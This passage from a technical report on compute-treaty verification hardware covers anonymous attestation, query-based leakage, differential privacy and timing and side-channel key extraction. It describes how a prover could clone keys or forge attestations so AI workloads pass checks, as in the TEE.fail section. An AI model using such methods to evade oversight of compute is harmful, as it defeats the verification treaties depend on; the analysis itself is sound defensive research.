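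A timestamp needs no request, but both sides have to trust the chip's clock. Petrie and Aarne include accurate timekeeping among the goals for flexHEG because some rules depend on time. An exact timestamp can undo a privacy measure elsewhere in the system. If the secure element finishes a check at 15:07 and holds the verdict until midnight to hide the time, a timestamp of 15:07 reveals it anyway. Clocks also drift at slightly different rates, and a verifier could use the drift to recognise a device. A clock that runs 20 parts per million fast gains about 1.7 seconds a day.

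An epoch identifier is an unpredictable value that all the chips receive at regular intervals and include in their reports until the next one arrives. It shows only that the chip made the report after the value came out. For daily verdicts, both states could contribute to a new value each midnight and publish it, so that neither could secretly send different chips different values. This dates reports less precisely, since a report with that day's value could be nearly 24 hours old. The verifier would also have to accept the old value for a short time after midnight, because messages already in transit would carry it.

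Epoch identifiers therefore suit scheduled verdicts better than tamper alarms. A verifier still needs a nonce or a very short epoch to check whether a chip is intact right now.

### Anonymous signatures and the need to count chips

A group signature proves that some member of a group signed a message without revealing which one. In the usual version, a group manager can identify the signer if there is a dispute. Direct anonymous attestation (DAA), which cryptographers developed for TPMs, removes that power. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) supports a version based on elliptic curves. In outline, DAA works as follows:

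1. The chip uses its permanent key to prove to an issuer that it is genuine. It receives a credential for a secret number $f$, which the issuer never sees.
2. To sign a verdict, the chip disguises the credential with fresh random numbers. It then proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing $f$ or the original credential. (Malicious firmware could hide data in those random numbers.)
3. If the two sides want limited linkability, they agree on a text called a basename. The chip turns the basename $b$ into a mathematical value $H(b)$ and attaches the pseudonym $P = H(b)^f$, with a proof that it used the same $f$ as in its credential.

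A chip always produces the same pseudonym for a given basename, but a different pseudonym for another basename. Nobody without $f$ can feasibly tell that the two pseudonyms came from the same chip.

A treaty could use each day's epoch identifier as the basename. The verifier would then expect 16,384 different pseudonyms a day from the data centre in the example. Two reports with the same pseudonym would suggest that somebody had cloned a key. The verifier could not use the signatures to link Monday's reports to Tuesday's.

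This would let the verifier count the chips reporting each day but not track any one chip over time. If the count was one short every day for a month, the verifier could not tell whether the prover had moved a single chip to a secret site or was repairing a different one each day. Clones would also be harder to investigate. Suppose the prover extracted a chip's secret and used it in a fake device that always reported "compliant", while the real chip did forbidden work and sent no reports. The verifier would receive one report from that key each day, as expected. A permanent identity would let the verifier connect the suspect chip with an earlier gap in its heartbeat, though it would not expose the fraud by itself.

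A compromised chip is also much harder to block when its pseudonym changes daily than when it has a permanent public key that can be put on a blacklist. If the chip's secret becomes public, the verifier can calculate the pseudonym for each day and reject the matching reports, but it can't do this if only the prover knows the secret.

The anonymity also depends on every other field in the report. If only 40 chips run an old driver version and each report includes the driver version, the verifier knows that a report with that version came from one of those 40 chips.

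The two sides could agree to lift the anonymity only during an investigation. An inspector at the data centre would ask each chip to recreate its pseudonym for the day of the suspicious report and look for a match. This would identify the chip without revealing its whole history. But the inspector would also learn which chip sent every other report that day, unless a trusted device compared the pseudonyms and showed only the match.

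## Can a verifier learn a secret by asking repeatedly?

Even a pass-or-fail verdict that arrives on schedule and carries no other information reveals the answer to one question, and a verifier that can change the question can learn far more than one fact. For example, you can find a number between 1 and 100 by asking whether it is above 50, then whether it is above 25 or 75, depending on the answer. Each answer halves the remaining possibilities. How well a pass-or-fail verdict protects the prover therefore depends on who chooses the questions and how many of them concern the same secret.

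### Finding the size of a training run

Suppose the verifier knows only that a finished training run used between $10^{24}$ and $10^{27}$ FLOP, and wants to place the figure within 10%. The number of 10% steps that span this thousandfold range is

$$\frac{\log 1000}{\log 1.1} \approx 72.5,$$

or 73 after rounding up. Seven yes-or-no questions can distinguish $2^7 = 128$ cases, so seven are enough.

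The table shows a search for the amount of compute used in the 90-day run described earlier, which was about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The verifier sets each threshold at the midpoint of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. All figures are in units of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

| Question | Is the total below this? | Answer | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | No | 3.16 to 100 |
| 2 | 17.8 | Yes | 3.16 to 17.8 |
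| 3 | 7.50 | Yes | 3.16 to 7.50 |
| 4 | 4.87 | No | 4.87 to 7.50 |
| 5 | 6.04 | Yes | 4.87 to 6.04 |
| 6 | 5.42 | Yes | 4.87 to 5.42 |
| 7 | 5.14 | Yes | 4.87 to 5.14 |

At one verdict a day the search takes a week. Greater precision is cheap, since ten questions would place the figure within 1%.

### Fixed thresholds and rule updates

A fixed threshold can also leak information, because the total it applies to grows. A treaty might require a developer to declare a run that passes $10^{25}$ FLOP and submit the model for safety tests at $5 \times 10^{25}$, while allowing runs to cross both thresholds. The cluster in the running example performs about $5.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP a day, so daily verdicts would show it crossing the first threshold on day 18 of the run and the second on day 89.

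The verifier does not know when the run began, but it sees 71 days between the two crossings. Dividing $4 \times 10^{25}$ by 71 gives the cluster's speed to within about 1%. At that speed the first $10^{25}$ FLOP took roughly 18 days, so the verifier can also work out the start date. Long pauses in the run would spoil the estimate.

A year of daily answers about whether a running total has crossed one threshold can leak at most about 8.5 bits, rather than one bit per day. The total never falls, so the answers can form only 366 patterns, one for a crossing on each of the 365 days and one for no crossing. If crossing the threshold is banned, an honest prover never does it, and the verifier learns only that the total stayed below the limit.

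A change to the rule can give the verifier a new question. If the parties lower a limit from $10^{26}$ to $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and the secure elements apply it to runs already on record, the next verdict narrows the range just as a step in the search would. In the flexHEG design, Petrie and Aarne would allow an update only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, approve it, so a prover with a veto could block an obvious search. But the design also allows different kinds of update to need different approvals, and an update could change the rules for approving later ones. If a treaty left "routine" threshold changes to a technical committee, the verifier might get its seven questions without anyone noticing a pattern.

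Repeated questioning is harder to control when the prover keeps old records. Cankaya wants the verifier to be able to re-examine stored evidence with newer software, because a cheat would then have to anticipate detection methods that nobody has invented yet. This also lets a spy ask new questions about an old run for as long as the prover keeps the data. Applying each new rule only to work that starts after its approval would prevent this, but it would also remove the deterrent Cankaya wants.

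### How accept-or-reject replies broke encryption

Cryptographic systems have leaked large secrets through one-bit answers. *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) described an attack on servers that used RSA, a widely used public-key encryption method. Before encrypting a message, the sender's software put it in a standard format that began with two fixed bytes. If the decrypted message was in the wrong format, the server sent back an error.

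RSA lets anyone multiply a hidden message without decrypting it. If $c$ is the encrypted form of $m$, and $e$ and $n$ are the public key, then $c \cdot s^e \bmod n$ is the encrypted form of $m \cdot s \bmod n$. The attacker sends altered messages with many values of $s$ and waits for the server to accept one. Acceptance means that the first two bytes are correct, which puts the multiplied message in a narrow range:

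$$2B \le (m \cdot s \bmod n) < 3B, \qquad B = 2^{8(k-2)},$$

where $k$ is the length of $n$ in bytes. Each acceptance rules out more candidates for $m$, and the attacker uses what is left to choose the next $s$. Once a single range remains, each acceptance roughly halves it.

Bleichenbacher expected the attack to take about one million ($2^{20}$) attempts for a 1,024-bit key. In tests with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys, it took between 300,000 and two million. Most attempts failed because a random message has about one chance in 360,000 of passing the format check, and an answer that is nearly always "no" carries little information. The attack recovered about a thousandth of a bit per attempt.

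In *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)* (2001), Manger describes a much faster attack on the revised standard that was meant to fix the problem. Some servers revealed whether the decrypted number was small enough to fit in the expected space, that is, whether it was below a threshold. The attacker doubles the hidden number until it crosses the threshold, then picks further multiples so that each answer cuts the range of possible values roughly in half. This takes about 1,100 questions for a 1,024-bit key and 2,200 for a 2,048-bit key, so each answer yields almost a full bit. The standard called for the same error message for both kinds of failure, but Manger pointed out that a misspelled word in one message or a more detailed log entry would be enough to tell them apart.

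Vaudenay showed in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002) that a similar attack works on encryption with a shared secret key. The software fills up the last block of a message with bytes whose value is the number added: 1, or 2 2, or 3 3 3. The attacker changes one byte of the preceding encrypted block, which changes the matching byte of the decrypted text. When the server accepts the padding, the text most likely ends in 1, and the attacker can work out the original byte. That takes 128 tries on average, so an eight-byte block takes 1,024. Guessing the whole block at once would take up to $256^8$ tries, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

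These attackers could send messages they had designed to a server whose secret stayed the same. A verifier that receives one verdict a day under a fixed rule cannot choose its queries this way, and a secure element does not need to run computations that the verifier sends it. Manger's result applies most directly to a verifier that can change a threshold. Bleichenbacher's result explains why ordinary compliance verdicts leak so little. When the limit is far from the true total, the verdict is almost certain in advance.

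### Rebuilding a record from approximate answers

A treaty might also allow questions about groups of chips, such as how many were training on a given day. Exact counts are dangerous. If 640 of the first 1,000 chips were training, and 639 of the first 999, then chip number 1,000 was training. It is less clear whether approximate counts would be safe.

Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003 that they often are not. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the result for a database of $n$ people, each with one secret bit. In the running example, the database covers $n = 16{,}384$ accelerators instead of people, and each secret bit records whether an accelerator was training on a certain day. The attacker asks how many members of a group have the bit set to 1, and each answer is off by at most $\alpha n$.

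In the first version of the attack, the attacker asks about every possible group of chips and then picks any list of bits whose counts are all within $\alpha n$ of the answers. That list is wrong about at most $4\alpha n$ chips. Consider the chips that were training but are marked idle on the list. The attacker asked about exactly that group, and the true count and the list's count are both within $\alpha n$ of the answer, so they differ by at most $2\alpha n$. The true count is the size of the group and the list's count is zero, so the group has at most $2\alpha n$ chips. The same limit applies to idle chips marked as training. With 5% error, the attacker gets at least 80% of the chips right.

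Nobody could ask all $2^{16{,}384}$ questions. Dinur and Nissim's second attack asks only about a number of random groups proportional to $n$, and a standard optimisation method quickly finds a list that fits the answers. The number of chips it gets wrong is at most proportional to the square of the error in each answer, $(\alpha n)^2$, so the attack works when that error is well below $\sqrt{n}$ (128 chips here). If answers are accurate to within 13 chips, the attack gets at most about 170 chips wrong, multiplied by a constant that depends on the details.

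A verifier restricted to yes-or-no answers could find each group's count by moving a threshold, using about ten questions per group to reach that accuracy. The whole attack would take more than 100,000 questions about a single day. That is unrealistic for daily verdicts, but not obviously unrealistic for automated questions about stored records. Reconstruction has also worked in practice. Researchers used it to recover data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent it, and a 2018 demonstration by the US Census Bureau led the bureau to adopt stronger protection for its 2020 census.

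### When a refusal is an answer

An auditor, human or automatic, can refuse any question whose answer would expose a secret, but the refusal itself can expose it. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give two examples from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim that are easy to adapt to data centres.

In the first, a verifier asks for the total compute of three training runs and learns that it is 15 units. It then asks for the largest of the three, and the auditor refuses. If the largest were 7, the answer would not give away any particular run, because the verifier could not tell which one it was. The answer would reveal the individual runs only if all three used 5 units, so the verifier can infer from the refusal that they did.

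The second example shows how an answer that is harmless by itself can complete the leak. Suppose three sites each spend between 0% and 100% of their computing time on training, and the auditor refuses any answer that would narrow a site's figure to a range of one percentage point or less. When the auditor refuses to give the sum for sites 1 and 2, the verifier can conclude that both figures are at most 1% or both are at least 99%. The verifier then asks for the sum for sites 2 and 3 and learns that it is 50%. Site 2 therefore can't be at 99% or more, so sites 1 and 2 are each at most 1%, and site 3 is between 49% and 50%.

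In the doctoral thesis *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, Kenthapadi reports that earlier auditing methods overlooked the information a refusal can reveal, and that an attacker could use some of these methods to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim published the remedy, simulatable auditing, in 2005. The auditor decides whether to refuse by looking only at the questions and the answers already given, never at the hidden data. The person asking could have predicted the decision, so they learn nothing new from it.

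Simulatable auditing leads to a lot of unnecessary refusals. Once the verifier knows that three runs total 15 units, a simulatable auditor must always refuse to name the largest, because the runs could be 5, 5 and 5, and the answer would then reveal all three. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes a method that avoids leakage through refusals for a mixture of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics.

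Negotiators can leak information in the same way. A prover that accepts thresholds of $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP but strongly objects to $5 \times 10^{25}$ has probably revealed something about its current run.

### Limiting the questions

The simplest protection is to agree on a fixed list of rules before anyone knows which answers will be awkward. If the only thresholds are $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP, the verifier can learn only which of three bands a run falls in, however often it asks. Daily verdicts would still reveal the day a run crossed each threshold. A fixed list also becomes outdated, since better training methods may make a dangerous model possible with less compute, and the prover can study what the list leaves out.

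A query budget allows new questions but caps their number. Three yes-or-no questions can divide the range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ into at most eight bands, and if the bands are equal on a logarithmic scale, the top of each is about 2.4 times the bottom. Each run needs a fixed budget that never renews. If the three questions renewed every year, a verifier could finish its seven-question search of an old run in the third year. Allied verifiers would also need to share one budget, because otherwise they could divide the questions between them and pool the answers.

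Whether the budget counts every verdict or only failures also matters. Ending the questioning after one "non-compliant" verdict would not protect the secret from a verifier that chooses the thresholds, because most of its questions can be ones the chip passes. Starting just below $10^{27}$ and descending in steps of 10%, it would receive 31 "compliant" verdicts for the example run, and the first failure, on question 32, would place the total within 10%. A similar cut-off did protect web servers from Vaudenay's attack, in which nearly all guesses fail. He found the attack impractical against servers that ended the session at the first padding error, because the attacker then had only a 1 in 256 chance of getting even one byte.

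A minimum spacing between thresholds suits the problem better. If every threshold must be at least ten times higher or lower than every other, a verifier can't locate a total more precisely than a factor of ten, however many questions it asks. The rule is also simulatable, because anyone can check a proposed threshold against the list of past ones without knowing the prover's total. It has to cover all past thresholds, because if it applied only to consecutive ones, a verifier could ask about $10^{26}$, then $5 \times 10^{24}$, then $5 \times 10^{25}$, and the first and third would be only a factor of two apart. The drawback is that the rule would prevent any modest correction to a treaty limit.

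Random sampling, as in Cankaya's proposed spot checks, limits how much of the record each question covers. If the verifier alone picks the sample, it can target records that interest it while claiming to choose at random. To prevent this, both sides could contribute random numbers and combine them to select the sample. Cankaya also suggests that the prover could supply a manifest saying what kind of object each group of hashes represents, so that the verifier can choose more useful targets, but this manifest would itself reveal what the servers were doing and when.

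Sampling does nothing for the records that it selects. Cohen and colleagues make this point with a database that answers every question from a random half of its entries. No attacker can reconstruct the missing half, but the answers may reveal everything about the half that remains. (How large a sample a verifier needs to catch cheating is a separate matter.)

### Adding noise to the verdict

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the answers would look much the same whether or not any single item were in the data. A procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two records $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one item and for any set of outcomes $S$,

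$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. Procedures usually provide this privacy by adding random noise in proportion to the effect one item can have. In the running example, let an item be one computing job of at most $\Delta = 10^{24}$ FLOP, just under two days' work for the cluster. With $\varepsilon = 1$, any sequence of verdicts is at most 2.7 times as likely with the job as without it.

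The values of $\varepsilon$ for separate answers add up, and the limit on their total is called the privacy budget. With simple accounting, each daily verdict would get $1/365$ of a year's budget. The typical noise would then be $365 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, more than three times the treaty limit of $10^{26}$, which would make the verdicts useless.

The sparse vector technique avoids this when nearly all answers fall on the same side of the threshold. In its standard form, it would work like this:

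1. The secure element adds random noise of typical size $2\Delta/\varepsilon$ to the limit and keeps the resulting threshold secret.
2. Each day it adds fresh noise of typical size $4\Delta/\varepsilon$ to the running total.
3. If the noisy total is below the noisy threshold, it reports "compliant" and carries on with the same threshold.
4. Otherwise it raises an alarm and stops. Continuing requires a new threshold and more budget.

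The "compliant" verdicts use no extra privacy budget, however many there are. Adding one job raises each day's total by at most $\Delta$, and raising the secret threshold by $\Delta$ as well would make the same "compliant" verdicts at least as likely as they were without the job. The noise in the threshold therefore hides the job from all of those verdicts at once. Half the budget covers these verdicts, and the other half covers the alarm. To allow several alarms without weakening the overall guarantee, the parties have to increase the noise in proportion to the number of alarms.

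The noise makes some verdicts wrong. The next table shows the chances of wrong verdicts over a whole run, with daily checks and the cluster working at its usual speed. In the second row, the alarm is set 20% above the legal limit to reduce false alarms for honest provers.

| Alarm set at | False alarm, honest run ending at $5 \times 10^{25}$ | False alarm, honest run ending at $9 \times 10^{25}$ | Missed violation, run ending at $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ |
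|---|---|---|---|
| $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ | About 1 in 50,000 | About 30% | About 0.04% |
| $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ | Less than 1 in a million | About 0.3% | About 70% |

The noise hardly affects a prover that stays far below the limit. A prover that uses most of its allowance faces either frequent false alarms or a rule that lets its rivals exceed the limit by 10% and usually go undetected. Daily checking shifts the errors towards false alarms, because one unlucky draw on any day is enough to trigger one. Petrie and Aarne want false positives to be rare so that they don't disrupt developers' work, and 30% is far too high for that.

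False alarms also cause diplomatic trouble. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheat can dismiss anomalies as malfunctions, and that an agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every technical fault as a violation. Deliberate noise would give a cheat that excuse. The secure element could resolve an alarm by repeating the check without noise, but the privacy guarantee would not cover that exact answer, so the treaty would need to limit how often these repeat checks happened.

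The guarantee may also cover less than the prover wants, because it hides a job of $10^{24}$ FLOP but not the rough size of a large run. A verifier free to choose thresholds could start at $10^{27}$ FLOP and lower the threshold in 10% steps, and the "compliant" verdicts along the way would use none of the privacy budget. The first alarm would usually reveal the example run's size to within about 20%. Hiding a 10% difference in that run's size at the same $\varepsilon$ would require five times as much noise. With that much noise, even a single check against the $10^{26}$ limit would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time for a prover that had used only half its allowance.

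## Can the duration of a check reveal what was checked?

If a check takes longer when there is more work to examine, a spying verifier can estimate the amount of work by timing the reply to each request. Timing can also expose the secret key that the secure element uses to sign its verdicts. A stolen key is most useful to a cheating prover, which could sign "compliant" verdicts for chips that are breaking the rules.

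### When more work means a longer check

In the running example, the secure element keeps a log with 28 bytes for each accelerator that took part in a job. If it hashes this log at one megabyte a second before signing the verdict, the hashing takes 459 milliseconds for a job on all 16,384 accelerators and 57 milliseconds for a job on 2,048. Because the flexHEG design would be open source, the verifier would know how to convert a delay into a number of accelerators.

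Varying network delays make the measurement less precise, but the verifier can reduce the error by averaging many replies. If the delays vary by about 5 milliseconds, the average of 100 replies is accurate to about half a millisecond, the time needed to hash the entries of 18 accelerators. At one verdict a day, 100 replies would take more than three months, and the job might have ended by then. A verifier that can send requests at any time could collect them in minutes.

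A check can also leak information by stopping early. If the secure element tests eight rules in order and stops at the first failure, a quick "non-compliant" verdict suggests that one of the first rules failed. The timing can add up to three bits of information to a verdict meant to reveal only that something was wrong. The timing of a "compliant" verdict can leak information too. Suppose the treaty requires a safety test for runs above $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and the secure element looks for the test certificate only when a run is that large. The verifier can then infer from a slower "compliant" verdict that the run has crossed the threshold.

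A verifier can measure a check's duration without sending a request. If every check starts at midnight and the verdict is sent as soon as it is ready, the verifier can work out the duration from the arrival time. The secure element can prevent this by holding the result until a fixed later time.

Even a check that always does the same amount of work can slow down if it shares hardware with the accelerators. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a program on one accelerator in a server while a language model ran on another. The program had no special privileges and could only time its own reads from the server's main memory, which slowed down when the other accelerator was writing to many parts of the same memory. Song and colleagues used the length of each slowdown to rank the model's answers by length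 almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. They could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with up to 95.5% accuracy for models that keep their refusals short.

The attack failed on about a third of fresh runs, and it did not work against a commercial-style setup that wrote to memory in short bursts. It also requires a program on the same server, which a remote verifier does not have. But a secure element that reads the server's main memory might be slowed in the same way, and its replies would then arrive later. In one test, heavy memory use on the other accelerator added about 80 nanoseconds to each read. At that rate, a check that made a million reads one after another would take 80 milliseconds longer, which is easy to detect from another continent.

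### How signing times give away a key

Many security chips sign messages with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). For each signature, the chip picks a new secret number $k$ and computes

$$s = k^{-1}(H(m) + d\,r) \bmod n,$$

where $d$ is the private key, $H(m)$ is the hash of the message, $n$ is a public constant, and $r$ is a number that the chip derives from $k$ and publishes with $s$. Anyone who learned $k$ for a single signature could solve the equation for $d$.

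Some chips sign slightly faster when $k$ begins with zeros, because they skip those digits. A fast signature therefore reveals that $k$ is small. If the first eight binary digits of $k$ are zero, the attacker learns eight bits. The private key is 256 bits long, so about 32 such signatures should contain enough information to find it. Standard mathematical methods can then search for the one key that makes every $k$ small.

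Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues showed in *TPM-FAIL* (2019) that this works on TPMs, whose signed quotes resemble compliance verdicts. They recovered keys from a separate chip made by STMicroelectronics and from Intel's firmware version, which runs on a small processor in the chipset. With precise timing, they needed 35 fast signatures from the STMicroelectronics chip, close to the theoretical 32, but they had to collect many more signatures to get them because most are not fast.

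| Target | Attacker's access | Signatures collected | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STMicroelectronics, ECDSA | Administrator of the same computer | 39,980 | 80 minutes |
| Intel, ECDSA | Administrator of the same computer | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Intel, Schnorr signatures | Administrator of the same computer | 1,040 | 3 minutes |
| Intel, ECDSA | Ordinary user of the same computer | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
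| Intel, ECDSA | Another computer on the local network | 44,032 | About 5 hours |

Moghimi and colleagues tested Schnorr signatures, a related method, using the TPM's own quote command, so the leak affected attestation directly. They also found the same leak on the mathematical curve that TPMs use for direct anonymous attestation, but they did not attack the anonymous scheme.

The network attack is the one a remote verifier could imitate. The target was a server that signed a message whenever a client connected, and the attacker was a client that connected repeatedly. A verifier that requests verdicts is in much the same position, because it receives readable signatures and knows when it asked for them. Collecting 44,032 signatures from one chip would take 120 years at one verdict a day, but two and a half days if the chip signed a reply to a ping every five seconds. The verifier could not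 speed this up by combining results from many chips, because each chip has its own key. An outsider who only watched encrypted traffic could not carry out the attack, because they would never see the signatures.

Better methods can also reduce the number of signatures needed. *Minerva* (Jancar, Sedlacek and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed the TPM-FAIL data and cut the number from about 40,000 to 900. The higher figure matches the STMicroelectronics chip, which Moghimi and colleagues had timed from the computer that contained it, so a verifier on the far side of the world would need more. Still, at one verdict a day, 900 would take about two and a half years to collect, and a verifier that stored its timing records could reanalyse them whenever a better method appeared.

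Jancar and colleagues had also found the same kind of flaw in a smart card and five software libraries. According to *Minerva*, a website by their Czech research group, CRoCS, they recovered the card's key from 2,100 signatures in about half an hour, using an ordinary laptop and card reader. The group is unsure whether the attack would work remotely. It does not count TPM-FAIL's network test as truly remote, because both computers were on the same switch, which adds very little noise.

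Manufacturers have fixed some of these flaws. Intel released new firmware in November 2019, and STMicroelectronics supplied an updated chip that resisted the attack when Moghimi and colleagues tested it. The libraries libgcrypt, wolfSSL and Crypto++ received fixes, but the Minerva website lists none for MatrixSSL or Java's SunEC. Owners of the affected smart cards probably cannot repair them, because they have no access to the firmware.

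These results matter for treaty hardware because Petrie and Aarne suggest existing TPM processors as a possible basis for a minimal secure element, which they require to do its cryptography without revealing information through timing or power use. A safety certificate would not be enough to establish that, since the vulnerable STMicroelectronics chip had passed an evaluation that covered timing attacks. The smart card was also certified, but one scheme did not require laboratories to test for side channels, and another explicitly excluded the vulnerable function.

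### Attacks that need the chip in hand

A chip also gives off faint electromagnetic signals as it works, and these can reveal how long individual steps take even when the total signing time does not. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) recorded these signals with a probe placed just above security chips made by Infineon. The time the chips took to invert $k$ (the $k^{-1}$ in the formula) varied. A few minutes of recording and about a day of computation were enough to recover the signing key of a YubiKey 5, a popular login device. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level security evaluations.

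Researchers had already tested related chips for timing leaks. Moghimi and colleagues noticed that an Infineon TPM's signing times varied but found no way to exploit the variation, and CRoCS's list of cards it considered secure included one with the same type of Infineon chip as the YubiKey. Roche later concluded that the whole TPM family was vulnerable, though he demonstrated full key recovery only on a smart card and a YubiKey. So passing one timing test does not rule out a leak that a probe could find.

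EUCLEAK requires the attacker to open the device, so a remote verifier could not use it. A prover could, because it owns the chips and can study spare ones indefinitely. Infineon has developed a fix, and Yubico switched to its own cryptographic software in May 2024. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, reports that YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are no longer vulnerable. Older ones cannot receive the new firmware, and according to Roche, most devices that use the faulty Infineon software cannot be updated either.

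Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked server processors used for confidential computing in *TEE.fail*. They recorded the traffic between the processor and a memory module with a home-made device that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such equipment. The processor encrypts its memory, but the same data stored in the same place always looks the same after encryption. They looked for repeated patterns while an Intel processor signed a single message, and used them to recover the key used for its attestations. With that key, they could forge statements that a computer was running protected software.

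They then extended the deception to NVIDIA accelerators by presenting a genuine attestation from an accelerator in another computer as their own. This let an AI workload pass NVIDIA's check while running with no protection. The Hacker News (2025) reported that some of the keys came from fully updated machines that Intel's system classed as trusted.

No software update will fix this. Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors, and both Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products are meant to resist. Some operators have responded by accepting attestations only from processors in places they consider secure. That works for a customer who trusts a cloud company's building, but under a treaty the building belongs to the prover, who is the likely attacker. This approach would also require the prover to disclose where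 its chips are. Petrie and Aarne had already judged that software protected only by confidential computing would probably not stop a sophisticated prover with unrestricted physical access, and TEE.fail suggests that the prover would not need to be very sophisticated.

NVIDIA's confidential mode for accelerators encrypts more traffic than it used to. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) lists as encrypted the data copied between the processor and the accelerator, commands sent to the accelerator, and traffic between accelerators. Encryption hides the contents but adds time for each byte and each transfer, so a larger transfer still takes longer. Anyone able to time the transfers could estimate how much data is moving. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's threat model assumes attackers can intercept traffic on the link between the processor and the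 accelerator.

Timing the transfers requires control of the server or something close to it, which a remote verifier doesn't have. The prover already knows what its own machines are doing. The leak would matter if the prover rented servers in another country, or if the verifier's software ran on the prover's machines. In the second case, the prover might learn how much data each spot check examined and adjust its cheating accordingly.

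Encryption on the accelerator can leak too. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) examines how NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100 load data from memory, and describes two timing leaks that exposed a complete key for AES, the most common secret-key encryption method. The timing differences are a few processor cycles, far too small to detect over a network, but the leaks are a good reason to keep a secure element's keys off the accelerator.

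### Constant-time code and blinding

Constant-time code takes the same steps whatever the secret is. When signing, it processes every digit of $k$, including leading zeros. The secure element could hide the workload in the same way, by always hashing a log padded with blanks to 16,384 entries and testing every rule even after one has failed. In the running example, every check would then take 459 milliseconds, which hardly matters for a daily verdict.

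Constant-time code is easy to get wrong, and CRoCS calls it surprisingly hard to hide even the length of $k$. Such code also does not protect against someone who can see more than the timing. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a constant-time ECDSA program on an AMD server because the pattern of encrypted memory revealed the secret.

Blinding mixes a secret with a fresh random number before a calculation and removes the random number afterwards, so the chip's behaviour depends on a disguised value that changes every time. *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, by Backes and Köpf, shows that blinding reduces the rate at which timing leaks a secret.

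The random number has to be large enough, though. Roche found that Infineon's chips blinded $k$ with a random number of only 32 bits. Once the disguised value is known, a computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities. Infineon's fix is to make the random number as long as the numbers used by the curve, typically 256 bits, which leaves too many possibilities to try. The choice of what to blind also matters. *Exclusive Exponent Blinding May Not Suffice to Prevent Timing Attacks on RSA* (Schindler, 2014) describes timing attacks that work when a chip blinds only the exponent, one of the numbers in an RSA calculation.

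Blinding protects keys but does not hide activity, because a random number can disguise a log's contents without changing its length.

### Separate hardware for the check

Song and colleagues found that two customers who do not trust each other are best placed on opposite sides of the server. When their accelerators used the same memory controller, the circuit that manages access to memory, activity on one slowed the other's reads by hundreds of nanoseconds. With separate controllers, the difference was less than one nanosecond. A secure element with its own processor and memory should benefit from the same kind of separation.

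This conflicts with the wish to deploy quickly. Petrie and Aarne consider several existing parts of AI servers that could run the check after a firmware change, including small processors on the accelerator chip and the controller that connects it to the network. They warn that reusing such parts may mean relaxing some of their security requirements. Baker and colleagues see a similar choice between security features built into AI chips and separate devices. Built-in features offer the clearest view of the work, while designers can optimise separate devices for security and add them to chips already in use. The design of a separate device is also easier for both sides to inspect. When Infineon offered Roche a repaired chip to test, he declined because he could not properly verify the repair without the source code.

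Separation does not stop a prover from physically probing the hardware. The flexHEG design relies on a tamper-proof enclosure for that, which must cover the memory as well as the processor to prevent an attack like TEE.fail. According to Petrie and Aarne, four commercial devices hold the top rating under the main US standard for such enclosures. Nobody has publicly broken them, but it is unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state.

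### Rounding response times

*A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks* (Köpf and Dürmuth, 2009) introduced a simpler defence, now called bucketing. The device takes as long as it needs to finish its calculation, but releases the answer only at one of a few permitted times after the request. This is like rounding every journey up to the next quarter of an hour.

Suppose a job in the running example can use any number of servers from 1 to 2,048, all equally likely, with eight accelerators in each. Knowing the exact number of servers then gives 11 bits of information. Each server adds 224 bytes to the log, which take 0.224 milliseconds to hash, so a verifier with accurate enough timing could learn all 11 bits. If response times are rounded to four permitted values, at about 115, 229, 344 and 459 milliseconds, the verifier learns only which quarter of the range the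 job falls in, which is 2 bits.

| Permitted response times | Bits revealed | Bits removed | Average added delay | Longest added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 11 | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| 16 | 4 | 7 | 14 ms | 28 ms |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 57 ms | 114 ms |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 115 ms | 229 ms |
| 1 | 0 | 11 | 229 ms | 459 ms |

For a daily verdict, the last row is the best choice because losing half a second a day doesn't matter. More permitted times make sense when a chip must produce verdicts often or when other work is waiting for the result.

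With more than one permitted time, repeated checks can reveal more than the table shows. For example, the log of a job on 512 servers takes just under 115 milliseconds to hash. If the processor's speed varies slightly, some replies will go out at 115 milliseconds and others at 229. A verifier that sees both can conclude that the job runs on very close to 512 servers. The secure element can avoid this by choosing the release time based on the log's length and leaving some spare time before each release.

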